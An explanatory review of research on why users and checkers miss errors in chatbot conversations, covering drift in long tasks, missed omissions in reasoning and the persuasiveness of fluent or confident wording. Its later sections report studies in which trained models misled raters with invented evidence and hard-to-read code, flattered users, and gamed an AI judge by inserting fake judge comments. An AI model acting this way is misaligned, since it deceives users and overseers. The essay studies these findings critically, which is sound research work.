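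The coherence score was mediocre from the start, which suggests that it is a crude measure for this task. "B holds 80 crates" followed by "B holds 65 crates" may look like a contradiction even when a delivery has left the warehouse in between. The score is informative mainly because it changed so little while accuracy collapsed. The consistency and stability figures come only from GPT-4o-mini, because the research budget didn't cover repeated answers from other models.

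Consistency is a much better sign of accuracy when there is no long conversation history. Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on four sets of separate questions and found a correlation of 0.93 between consistency and accuracy, where 1 is perfect. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was close to zero, and Phi-2, the least accurate model, had the highest coherence score. A long history probably weakens the link between consistency and accuracy because every repeated answer can start from the same wrong figure.

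### Judging a conversation by its coherence

A reader who trusts a reply because its steps fit together checks much the same thing as the coherence score, and would miss the same errors. This is an inference, since no human readers took part in either of Şenol's studies. People know things the scores leave out; a warehouse manager, for example, might remember the correction. But readers also respond to surface features such as confident wording, which could make them less careful.

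Getting the same answer again in the same chat is also weak evidence that it is correct, because the new answer draws on the same history. It is safer to restate the facts in a new chat, or to recalculate from the last figure that someone confirmed outside the conversation.

Şenol also tried to detect the decline automatically, with programs that raise an alarm when a score leaves its normal range. In conversations with the full history, accuracy began to fall in the first few turns, so the programs had no earlier period from which to learn the normal range. Conversations with a correct summary were a fairer test, because accuracy in them fell only when the questions became harder. With Llama-3 70B, an alarm based on coherence went off in 11 of the 18 conversations that became harder, but also in 6 of the 12 that did not.

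A single conversation also contains too few answers to reveal a moderate decline, even to someone who can check every one of them. Suppose accuracy falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the checker raises an alarm when the share of correct answers among the last *n* is suspiciously low. To catch the fall 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the drop must satisfy roughly

*p*₀ − *p*₁ ≥ (1.64 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / √*n*

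If accuracy is normally 0.8 and the checker looks once at 20 answers, accuracy must drop by at least 0.24 for the checker to detect the decline. If the checker looks again after every turn from 34 to 100, keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% raises the required drop to 0.38. Pooling six conversations that decline at the same time lowers the single-look figure to 0.10. A company that runs thousands of conversations can pool them, but a user normally has only one.

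### Why the correct summary is an upper bound

With the summary, the model received only the current state and the user's latest message. Over all 100 turns, its accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher than with the full history. Its input at turn 100 shrank from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.

But the summary came from the same program that works out the correct answers. In the warehouse example, it would list 70 crates after turn 8 even if the model had said 80, an error that a summary written by the model could repeat. Şenol therefore treats the result as an upper limit on what a compact memory could achieve, and expects summaries written by models to do worse.

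Some businesses could come close to this limit. If a database holds the stock figures, the chat software can insert the current figure at every turn, so the model never has to rely on its own earlier arithmetic. A person talking through a legal argument or a research idea usually has no such record.

### How past errors lead to new ones

Unlike CDR-Stream, the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues separates the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it. The researchers inserted the earlier totals themselves, so they could change the share of wrong ones while keeping the number of turns the same.

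When the history was fully correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the accuracy they lost after wrong totals was due to the errors and not the length of the conversation. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so they tend to follow a series of wrong totals with another.

Telling Gemma 3 models to recheck the old total before adding the new number helped at first, but the checks made them run out of context sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models, which had not shown the effect, gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, where only the last total matters, but in the warehouse case it could remove the correction the model needs.

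Errors can also affect things outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments with planted histories have no environment outside the text. If an assistant has wrongly entered 80 crates in a stock database, deleting its message leaves the entry in place and removes the model's record of how it got there.

### Plans that break an accepted rule

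In the warehouse, the model's record of the situation is wrong, but a model can also give a wrong answer when its record is right. For example, a scheduling assistant might confirm that Bob is not available on Tuesday and later schedule him for that day. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) studied such errors with DRIFT-Bench, a set of 816 test problems about logic puzzles, schedules and seating plans.

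The user adds one to three rules per turn for four to ten turns, and the model returns a complete plan each time. Software collects the rules in a list, and a logic solver checks whether all the rules can hold at once and whether the plan obeys them. In one problem, the user says at turn 1 that Karen sits in seat 3, but at turn 4 Qwen3-8B puts her in seat 4. The rules still don't contradict each other, so a program that checks only the list misses this kind of error, which Kawada calls satisfiable drift.

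The most accurate method gave the model feedback on failed checks and up to two more attempts. Of the errors that remained, 98% to 100% were cases of drift, and almost none were contradictions among the rules. This is less surprising given that Kawada generated the rules so that they never conflict, so the list could become contradictory only if the software recorded a rule wrongly. The study also does not break down errors in this way for the methods without feedback.

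Kawada describes drift as forgetting, but some plans broke a rule that the user had just given. In the same seating problem, the user asked at turn 2 to keep Charlie and Frank apart, and the model immediately seated them next to each other. Accuracy fell steeply as the rules accumulated. With feedback, gpt-oss-120b, the largest of the four models, dropped from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10. Unlike Şenol, Kawada did not hold difficulty fixed, and a plan is harder to get right with a dozen rules than with two.

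A user who asks the assistant to repeat the rules may get a correct list and feel reassured, even though the plan breaks one of them. To catch the error, the user has to check the plan against each rule.

### Long tasks with 2026 models

Newer models also lose accuracy over long tasks. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 68 data-analysis projects with about 33 requests each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a project. Between 52% and 69% of failures were long-horizon errors, mostly mistakes carried forward from earlier requests or failures to track the current state of the analysis. Accuracy was also lower on requests to return to an earlier version or combine several, so length is not the only cause.

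Errors can accumulate even without chat history. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit a document and then reverse the edit, so that a perfect model would restore the original. In one case, the model split a ledger by expense type and then merged it again. Each edit took place in a new session, and only the documents carried over. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had damaged 25% of the content on average. Starting a new chat therefore offers little protection if the user pastes in the damaged document.

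Most of the damage came from a few bad edits among nearly perfect ones. After two edits, 14% of GPT 5.4's runs had lost at least ten points in a single round trip (an edit and its reversal), and after twenty edits, 55% had. A user who carefully checked the first two edits would usually have found no serious damage and might have stopped checking. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. A missing section is fairly easy to spot, but a ledger with a changed amount still looks complete.

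Models are improving quickly on this test. GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. But even small error rates add up over a long task. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of command-line tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44%. Sonnet 5.5 got through each segment of a task about 88% of the time. At that rate, it would get through all six segments of a six-segment task about 46% of the time (0.88⁶).

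## Missing steps and confident wording in written reasoning

The coherence score that Şenol tested detects sentences that contradict their neighbors, so it misses replies that are wrong but internally consistent. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested what human readers miss by putting flaws into written reasoning and asking 800 people whether it contained an error. About two thirds of readers flagged a contradiction or an invented detail, but only 39% flagged a missing step.

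The texts were reasoning chains, in which a model writes out the steps that lead to its answer. These steps are meant to let users check the answer, which works only if users notice when a step is bad or missing.

### Three ways to damage an argument

The researchers took 400 scenarios from a collection called MORALISE. Each pairs a picture with a short text and is labeled as morally acceptable or not. Each scenario had two items, one in which the model's verdict matched the label and one in which it did not. The researchers had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, write a clean chain of reasoning for each item, with instructions to describe only what it could see or read and to skip no critical step. A newer model and two people then checked that the chains had no flaws.

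Next, a model picked out the sentences the verdict depended on, and the researchers either left the chain clean or altered it in one of three ways. An omission deletes one of these sentences and smooths over the gap. A contradiction rewrites a sentence to conflict with the rest of the chain. A hallucination adds a believable detail that neither the picture nor the text supports.

In an invented example, a picture shows a girl on a bicycle, and the text says she took the bicycle from a neighbor's garden without asking.

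| Version | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Clean | The bicycle belongs to the neighbor. The girl did not have permission to use it. Using people's things without permission is wrong, so what she did is wrong. |
| Omission | The bicycle belongs to the neighbor. Using people's things without permission is wrong, so what she did is wrong. |
| Contradiction | The bicycle belongs to the neighbor. The girl had permission to use it. Using people's things without permission is wrong, so what she did is wrong. |
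| Hallucination | The bicycle belongs to the neighbor, who is running after the girl and shouting. She did not have permission to use it. Using people's things without permission is wrong, so what she did is wrong. |

Two people reviewed 120 of the altered chains. They found the intended flaw in 96% of them and an unintended one in 3%.

The researchers also gave each item one of three tones by swapping a few words, which hardly changed its length. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral version used "likely" and "suggests", and the confident version used "definitely" and "it is evident that".

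The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each saw only one item, so seeing one flawed chain of reasoning could not make anyone check the next more carefully. They were asked, in a fixed order, whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. They answered the last two questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

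### What readers flagged

| Reasoning chain | Readers who flagged an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% is the false alarm rate, which is the baseline for the other rows. Some people flag an error in any text, and readers could answer only yes or no, so a reader who said yes to a damaged chain may have been objecting to something other than the damage. Compared with a clean chain, a contradiction led about 54 more readers in every hundred to flag an error, while a missing step led only 24 more.

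Omissions also reduced agreement less, by only 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 for contradictions and 0.8 for hallucinations. Park and colleagues describe the danger as blind trust, which seems too strong, since even the clean chains got an average trust rating below the middle of the scale. Readers were fairly wary of the system in general, but this didn't help them much with missing steps.

Ordinary readers probably do worse than these rates suggest. The researchers regard their question as a test of the spontaneous scrutiny people apply when they skim an explanation. But asking people whether a text contains an error gives them a reason to look for one, and chatbot users are seldom asked.

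### Why a missing step escapes

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a hallucination by checking a claim against the picture. But every remaining sentence can be true after an omission, so the reader has to work out what is missing.

Readers also tend to fill in missing steps without noticing. People often leave out premises in ordinary speech because listeners can fill them in. "It's raining, so take an umbrella" doesn't mention that umbrellas keep off rain. Logicians call such an argument an enthymeme. Park and colleagues suggest that readers treated the damaged chains the same way, assuming the missing step was too obvious to state, supplying it themselves and then judging the completed argument.

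Filling in the missing step was often harmless in this experiment. The researchers made omissions by deleting a step from a chain of reasoning they had already checked, so the missing sentence was usually true. In the bicycle example, a reader who assumes that the girl had no permission misses a gap in the explanation but believes nothing false, because the text says she didn't ask. Some of the 61% who flagged nothing may have seen the gap and decided that it didn't count as an error, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, so the 39% may understate how well people spot omissions that matter.

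Filling in a missing premise does harm when the premise is false. In the earlier budget conversation, the model replied that a rise of 20% and a fall of 20% cancel out, leaving the cost at 50,000. That follows only if both percentages apply to the same amount. The reply omits this premise, and a user who supplies it without noticing has done part of the model's reasoning. If the model had written "the fall removes 20% of 50,000", the user would have had a specific false statement to catch.

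A reader can look for this kind of gap by asking at each "so" or "therefore" what else would have to be true. This takes effort at every step, including those where nothing is wrong.

### Agreeing with the conclusion

Readers who agreed with the verdict were less likely to flag an error (correlation −0.29), as were readers who trusted the system (−0.45). Agreement and trust were much more strongly correlated with each other (0.82), which suggests that people who said they trusted the system mostly meant that they agreed with its answer.

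Agreement might reduce scrutiny because people usually read an argument closely to decide whether to accept its conclusion. If they already accept it, they have little to gain from reading closely. A user who expects the two percentage changes to cancel has no reason to study how the model got back to 50,000.

But the correlations don't show that agreement causes people to pay less attention, as Park and colleagues say explicitly. Finding an error can also make a person disagree with the verdict, which would produce the same pattern. The order of the questions makes this more likely, because participants rated their agreement just after saying whether they saw an error. Some people may also be harder to please, and so flag more errors and agree less.

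The verdicts are somewhat better evidence because participants did not choose which one they saw. The next table shows the share of participants who flagged an error, split by whether the verdict matched the scenario's label.

| Reasoning chain | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

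People flagged errors far more often when the verdict contradicted the label, which most of them probably agreed with. On chains with no flaw, average agreement was 5.86 when the verdict matched the label and 2.54 when it didn't. An unwelcome conclusion does seem to make readers more critical, but of sound reasoning as well as flawed reasoning. Flagging rose by 23 points on chains with no flaw, 17 on chains with omissions and 27 on each of the other two types of flaw, so the extra suspicion did little to help readers tell the flawed chains from the sound ones.

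Some of the 27% may not be mistaken, either. A clean chain for an unpopular verdict has to rely on a premise most people reject, such as that taking a neighbor's bicycle is fine if you return it. A reader could fairly call that premise an error, even though the chain has no missing steps or contradictions.

When readers missed a flaw, they rated the chain almost as highly as a clean one, with average agreement of 4.08 and average trust of 3.12. When they flagged the flaw, agreement averaged 3.30 and trust 1.99. In 27.5% of the omission trials, the reader missed the flaw and also rated agreement or trust at 5 or higher, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. An appendix to the paper gives 35% to 42% for omissions, so the exact rate is unclear, but both versions put it well above the rates for the other two flaws.

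### Confident wording

Across all the chains, 50.4% of readers flagged an error when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. In a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios, confident wording multiplied the odds of flagging an error by about 0.61 compared with neutral wording. Agreement and trust barely changed with the wording.

That last result is a little surprising because "it is evident that" seems to have discouraged people from questioning the steps without making them more convinced of the conclusion. A user who checks whether they feel more convinced would therefore notice nothing unusual.

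The effect of confident wording is modest, and it may partly reflect people being less willing to flag anything, right or wrong. The three percentages average 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of chain (48%) and well below the average for the three damaged kinds (58%). They therefore appear to include clean chains, where flagging an error is a false alarm. Park and colleagues report that the drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that people also caught fewer real errors.

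Hedging helped little, and the 3-point difference between hedged and neutral wording could easily be chance. Telling a chatbot to sound less certain is therefore unlikely to make its users read carefully.

Park and colleagues also found words of certainty in roughly 35% to 50% of models' explanations and words of doubt in 24% to 48%. Two of their three prompts asked the models to state how certain they were, so these figures are a poor guide to how confident a chatbot sounds when nobody asks how certain it is.

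### Models on the same task

The researchers gave the error question to six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like people, the models often missed omissions. Depending on the model, they caught only 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of hallucinations.

Repeating the check did not fix this. In a separate test, the model checked each chain five times. It caught contradictions in every attempt and omissions in 28.4% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 28.4% chance of catching an omission, the model would have caught about 81% of the omissions at least once (1 − 0.716⁵), but it caught 42%. It kept missing the same ones, so a user who repeats a check and again sees no errors reported has learned little.

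Changing the question made much more difference.

| What the checking model was told to do | False alarms on clean chains | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Look for the three flaws, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Check in particular for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

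When given definitions of the flaws, the model caught more than twice as many omissions and raised no more false alarms. It could evidently recognize most omissions but did not look for them, or did not count them as errors, until it was told to. The same may be true of people, who were asked only the general question, but nobody has tested this with human readers on these chains. The last row shows the effect of searching too aggressively, with half of the clean chains wrongly flagged.

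To measure how common omissions are, Park and colleagues collected explanations of 200 scenarios from each of the six models and had GPT-5.2 label the flaws. Omissions were the most common flaw in every model's explanations. The paper reports them in 56% to 68% of explanations, but it also reports that only 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations contained any flaw, so the 56% to 68% range is probably a share of the flaws found.

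Even the 23% figure is doubtful, because the labels came from the prompt with definitions, which wrongly flags 20% of clean chains. A model that made no errors would therefore be expected to score about 20%. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to use only information it could see or read, the rate fell to 19%. Two people who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with 92% of them, though. Omissions may well be the most common flaw in real reasoning chains, but the study doesn't reliably estimate how many chains contain one.

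### Moral questions and arithmetic

Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a hard case for readers. A reader cannot calculate whether the girl was wrong to take the bicycle, so they cannot find a flaw in the reasoning by noticing a wrong answer. They have only the reasoning and their own opinion of the case to judge by, which makes moral questions a good way to study how people read an argument.

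They are less useful for predicting how many errors people would catch in a budget or a proof. Someone who recalculates the cost gets 48,000 and knows that the model went wrong somewhere, even without seeing the missing premise. In arithmetic a step is either needed or not, but people can reasonably disagree about which premises a moral argument has to spell out. Even the two AI models that screened the clean chains disagreed, mainly about subtle omissions.

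In other respects the task was easier than a real conversation. The reader had one short chain on the screen, with the picture next to it. An invented detail in a chatbot's reply usually comes with no picture to check it against, and two contradictory statements may be thirty turns apart. The detection rates of 66% and 69% for those flaws depended on readers being able to see everything they needed to catch them.

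### Why easy reading feels like truth

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it is to take in information. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz, who showed people true and false statements in either black or yellow ink on white. People judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, but judged the black ones true more often than that, whether or not the statements were true.

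People also tend to rate a statement as more true if they have come across it before, even in passing. *Illusory implications* (2025) gives two possible explanations. People may believe every idea at first and have to make an effort to reject it afterwards, or they may mistake the ease of processing a familiar statement for a sign that it is true.

If the second explanation is right, repeating a wrong figure over a long conversation makes it more believable. By turn 12 of the budget conversation, the user has seen the cost of 50,000 three times, and it may seem better established than it did at the start, although nobody has checked it. This is an extrapolation from experiments with isolated statements.

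The ink experiment also applies less directly to chatbots, because a chatbot's sentences are easy to read for their wording rather than their print. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested wording directly. According to Radboud's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

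Accuracy may still have mattered to readers. The comparison is between a chatbot with good style but bad facts and one with bad style but good facts, so a tie suggests that style made up for the errors. The ratings also don't measure how often readers noticed errors, because a reader might spot a mistake and still like the chatbot.

People have some reason to rely on fluency, since a hesitant, muddled explanation from a person often means they don't know the subject well. With a language model, that sign is usually missing. Tiredness probably makes people rely on fluency more. Oliveira and colleagues observed three raters who relied increasingly on surface features as the material became denser.

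### A chatty assistant and a button for checking

Wording can also make a chatbot seem more like a person. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, and the assistant replied with misinformation in a more or less conversational style. Participants trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational.

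Liao and Sundar trace this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or sense emotions. A conversational style makes people less likely to apply it. Some of the false claims were far from plausible, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The conversational style made even claims like this more credible, though that doesn't mean most people believed them.

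The experiment also tested three ways of encouraging people to check the information. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had to click a button to check it before going on, and one could choose whether to click the button. A fourth group got no help. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

People who choose to check may already have doubts, so their lower trust may not be due to the check. The group that had to click provides more reliable evidence because its members did not choose whether to check. In every group, though, the assistant always gave false information, so any drop in trust looked like an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether checking made people better at separating true claims from false ones or just more skeptical of the assistant.

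The icon's weak effect fits with *AI talking science*, a study by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues of a chatbot that answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The researchers told some of the 508 participants that the chatbot's training data was uncertain, but this had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. A general warning applies equally to every sentence, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt one figure more than another.

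A voluntary button for checking may mostly reach people who would have checked anyway. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that the decision to check depended on the user, with some always checking and others never. It also found that a warm style made users agree more with wrong answers.

Checking can even make people more likely to accept an answer. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, 15 people judged a chatbot's answers, first without search results and then with them. With the results, they rejected fewer correct answers on average (6.3, down from 8.4) but accepted slightly more wrong ones (1.5, up from 1.0), though the second change narrowly missed statistical significance. The time they spent on each answer doubled, from 39 seconds to 82. Participants who examined the sources in more depth were better at rejecting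 wrong answers, while a quick look tended to make people accept them.

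## Whether training on human approval makes errors more convincing

Developers ask people, called raters, to judge a chatbot's replies, then train it to produce replies that raters approve of. If raters, like other readers, miss subtle errors, the trained model's remaining errors may be mostly subtle ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that people approved 65% of a model's wrong answers after such training, up from 41% before. Critics have since found serious flaws in the training setup, which weaken this evidence.

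### How approval selects errors

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Typically, raters compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its replies highly.

Raters can only reward what looks right to them, which is the same as rewarding correct answers if they can tell right from wrong. Otherwise, a wrong reply that looks right scores as well as a correct one. Training makes the errors that raters notice rarer, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss.

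In an invented example, a model gives three kinds of reply, and training makes each kind more or less common in proportion to how often raters approve of it.

| Kind of reply | Share before training | Raters approve | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 90% | 83% |
| Obvious error | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Subtle error | 10% | 80% | 12% |

If a kind of reply has an old share *p* and an approval rate *a*, its new share is *pa* divided by the sum of *pa* over all kinds. Here the sum is 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.65, so the share of subtle errors becomes 0.08 / 0.65, or 12%.

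Training reduces the share of replies with errors from 40% to 17%. But raters would reject about 73% of the errors made before training and only 39% of those made after it, so the number of errors they approve hardly changes, from 11 per hundred replies to about 10.

The result depends on raters missing the subtle errors. If they also approved only 10% of the subtle errors, errors would fall to 7% of replies, and those that remained would be no harder to notice than before.

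In this example, the model could already write all three kinds of reply, and selection changed only how often it wrote each one. It didn't make any single error more convincing. A stronger claim is that training teaches models to argue for their errors, for instance by supporting a wrong answer with an invented statistic. Selection alone can leave users better off by reducing the total number of errors, but a model that has learned to persuade could produce a convincing error whenever it doesn't know the answer.

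### An experiment with timed raters

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Raters had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. They could read the text in the first task and run their own tests in the second.

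The 35 raters for the reading task included teachers, writers and editors. The 10 raters for the programming task were mostly students with experience in Python. The researchers had dropped people who did badly in a trial phase, including some who simply agreed with the model. None of the raters knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

For the reading task, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with two reward models. One was built for this task, and the other was trained on people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, not on human approval.

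| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the first and last increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, approval of wrong answers rose by about 60% in both cases.

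The models did not get better at the tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about rewards in training, reports one of the results, in which human approval rose by 9.4 points while true correctness fell by 1.8 points.

In the reading task, raters may have approved more wrong answers partly because they approved more answers of every kind. With the general reward model, their approval of wrong answers rose by 23.5 points. About half the answers were wrong, so this alone should have raised their overall error rate by nearly 12 points. The rate rose by only 7.4 points, from 40.8% to 48.2%, so raters were probably also rejecting fewer correct answers. In the programming task, the overall error rate rose by 14.4 points.

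Careless rating doesn't seem to explain the results. Raters in the reading task used their full three minutes before and after the model's training, and those in the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes with the trained model, depending on the task and reward, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people.

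The researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### How the wrong answers changed

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained version might give a precise-looking statistic, and one rater cited such a statistic as the reason for agreeing. The trained version also made subtler logical mistakes and argued for the same answer throughout, while the untrained version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

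The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate, named parts. Raters who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only about 27% of the tests in APPS.

These changes look like persuasion, though selection could explain some of them. A model trained to write programs that pass two easy tests may well write programs that pass a hurried rater's simple tests, without having learned anything about people. Selection is a weaker explanation for the reading results. Of the 250 questions in each comparison, the researchers chose 200 on which the two versions of the model were either both right or both wrong, so the rise in approval can't come mainly from the trained model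 failing on different, more deceptive questions. It must have given more convincing wrong answers to the same questions, although it could have done so by more often choosing arguments it could already write.

### Flaws in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) present the main challenge to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They planned to build on the work, but when they reran the code for the reading task, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

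They traced this to a setting that cut each text off after a few hundred tokens. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened texts contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86% to 89% did not, so in most cases the model could only guess. The reward model did not see the text at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it.

When the newer Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2 and both models received the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. In the original experiment, the reward rose while accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%.

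Chandna and colleagues had also changed the instructions, including telling the model to reason before answering. To separate the effects of these changes, they ran the new setup again without the missing information. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing information therefore explains why the original model learned so little, but it can't be the only reason the model learned to earn reward without being right, a problem called reward hacking. The older model or the original instructions must also have contributed, so Chandna and colleagues go too far when they say the missing information was entirely responsible.

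The rerun covers only the reading task with the general reward model, and neither increase in the abstract comes from that setting. The 24.1-point increase comes from the reward model built for the reading task, whose code has the same flaw, but nobody retrained it with the full text. The 18.3-point increase comes from the programming task. Chandna and colleagues found that the code for that task cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. It also limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat the training for this task.

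They also didn't repeat the part with human raters. Their corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those answers are. In the invented example above, errors became both rarer and harder to notice, so a large gain in accuracy doesn't rule out selection.

Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because a real rater with little time can't check every answer against a long text. They also say that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they neither told the models to deceive nor directly rewarded deception. They did not present new experiments.

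The reply is a reasonable defense of hiding the text from the reward model, though the original paper did not mention this choice. It is less convincing about the model being trained, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold the text from the model that has to answer the question. The experiment is best read as a test of what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to find the right answer. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary training has this problem.

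Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial products that learned from their users' reactions rather than from paid raters' judgments.

### Whether raters prefer convincing wrong answers

The selection argument assumes that people sometimes prefer a wrong reply to a correct one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this assumption in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a false theory. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They then compared replies that convincingly agreed with the user to replies that corrected the misconception.

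The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually scored it above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters didn't hold these false beliefs, so flattery can't explain why they sometimes chose agreement. They couldn't look anything up, and some evidently found the wrong argument more convincing.

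The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because each was the one another reward model rated best out of 4,096 attempts. Sharma and colleagues also had Claude 2's reward model choose among 4,096 replies from a model told to agree with users. For the hardest misconceptions, it chose a false reply about 75% of the time. No truthful reply was available about 25% of the time, so in about half of these cases the reward model chose a false reply over a truthful one. Even so, choosing replies this way made the model more truthful overall than not choosing at all.

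Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies, using an AI model to grade how far each reply validated what the user had said. Raters chose the more validating reply in a pair about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had also analyzed, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

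Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters still preferred the more validating reply by a margin of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they chose the less validating reply slightly more often. Those raters came from five countries and took part in a project about differing values, which may have made them less inclined to reward agreement.

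A weak preference can have a large effect if training applies it repeatedly. A kind of reply that wins 59% of comparisons has odds of about 1.4 to 1, and five rounds of selection at those odds would make it about six times as common relative to the alternative. This calculation only shows how small advantages compound, because real training usually limits how far the model can move from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives formal conditions that link preferences in the data to a tilted reward and then to changes in the model's behavior.

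A wrong reply can also win approval without agreeing with the user. In the budget conversation, the user had no opinion about the cost before the model gave the wrong figure, so there was nothing to agree with. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favored jargon and vague statements more than people did. Language models acting as judges preferred sycophantic replies about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore strengthen selection for misleading replies.

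### Tests on newer models

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested training with an AI judge. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of readings in which it accepted the answer. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in training.

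Accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model took more shortcuts in its reasoning, used authoritative language and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. It also learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

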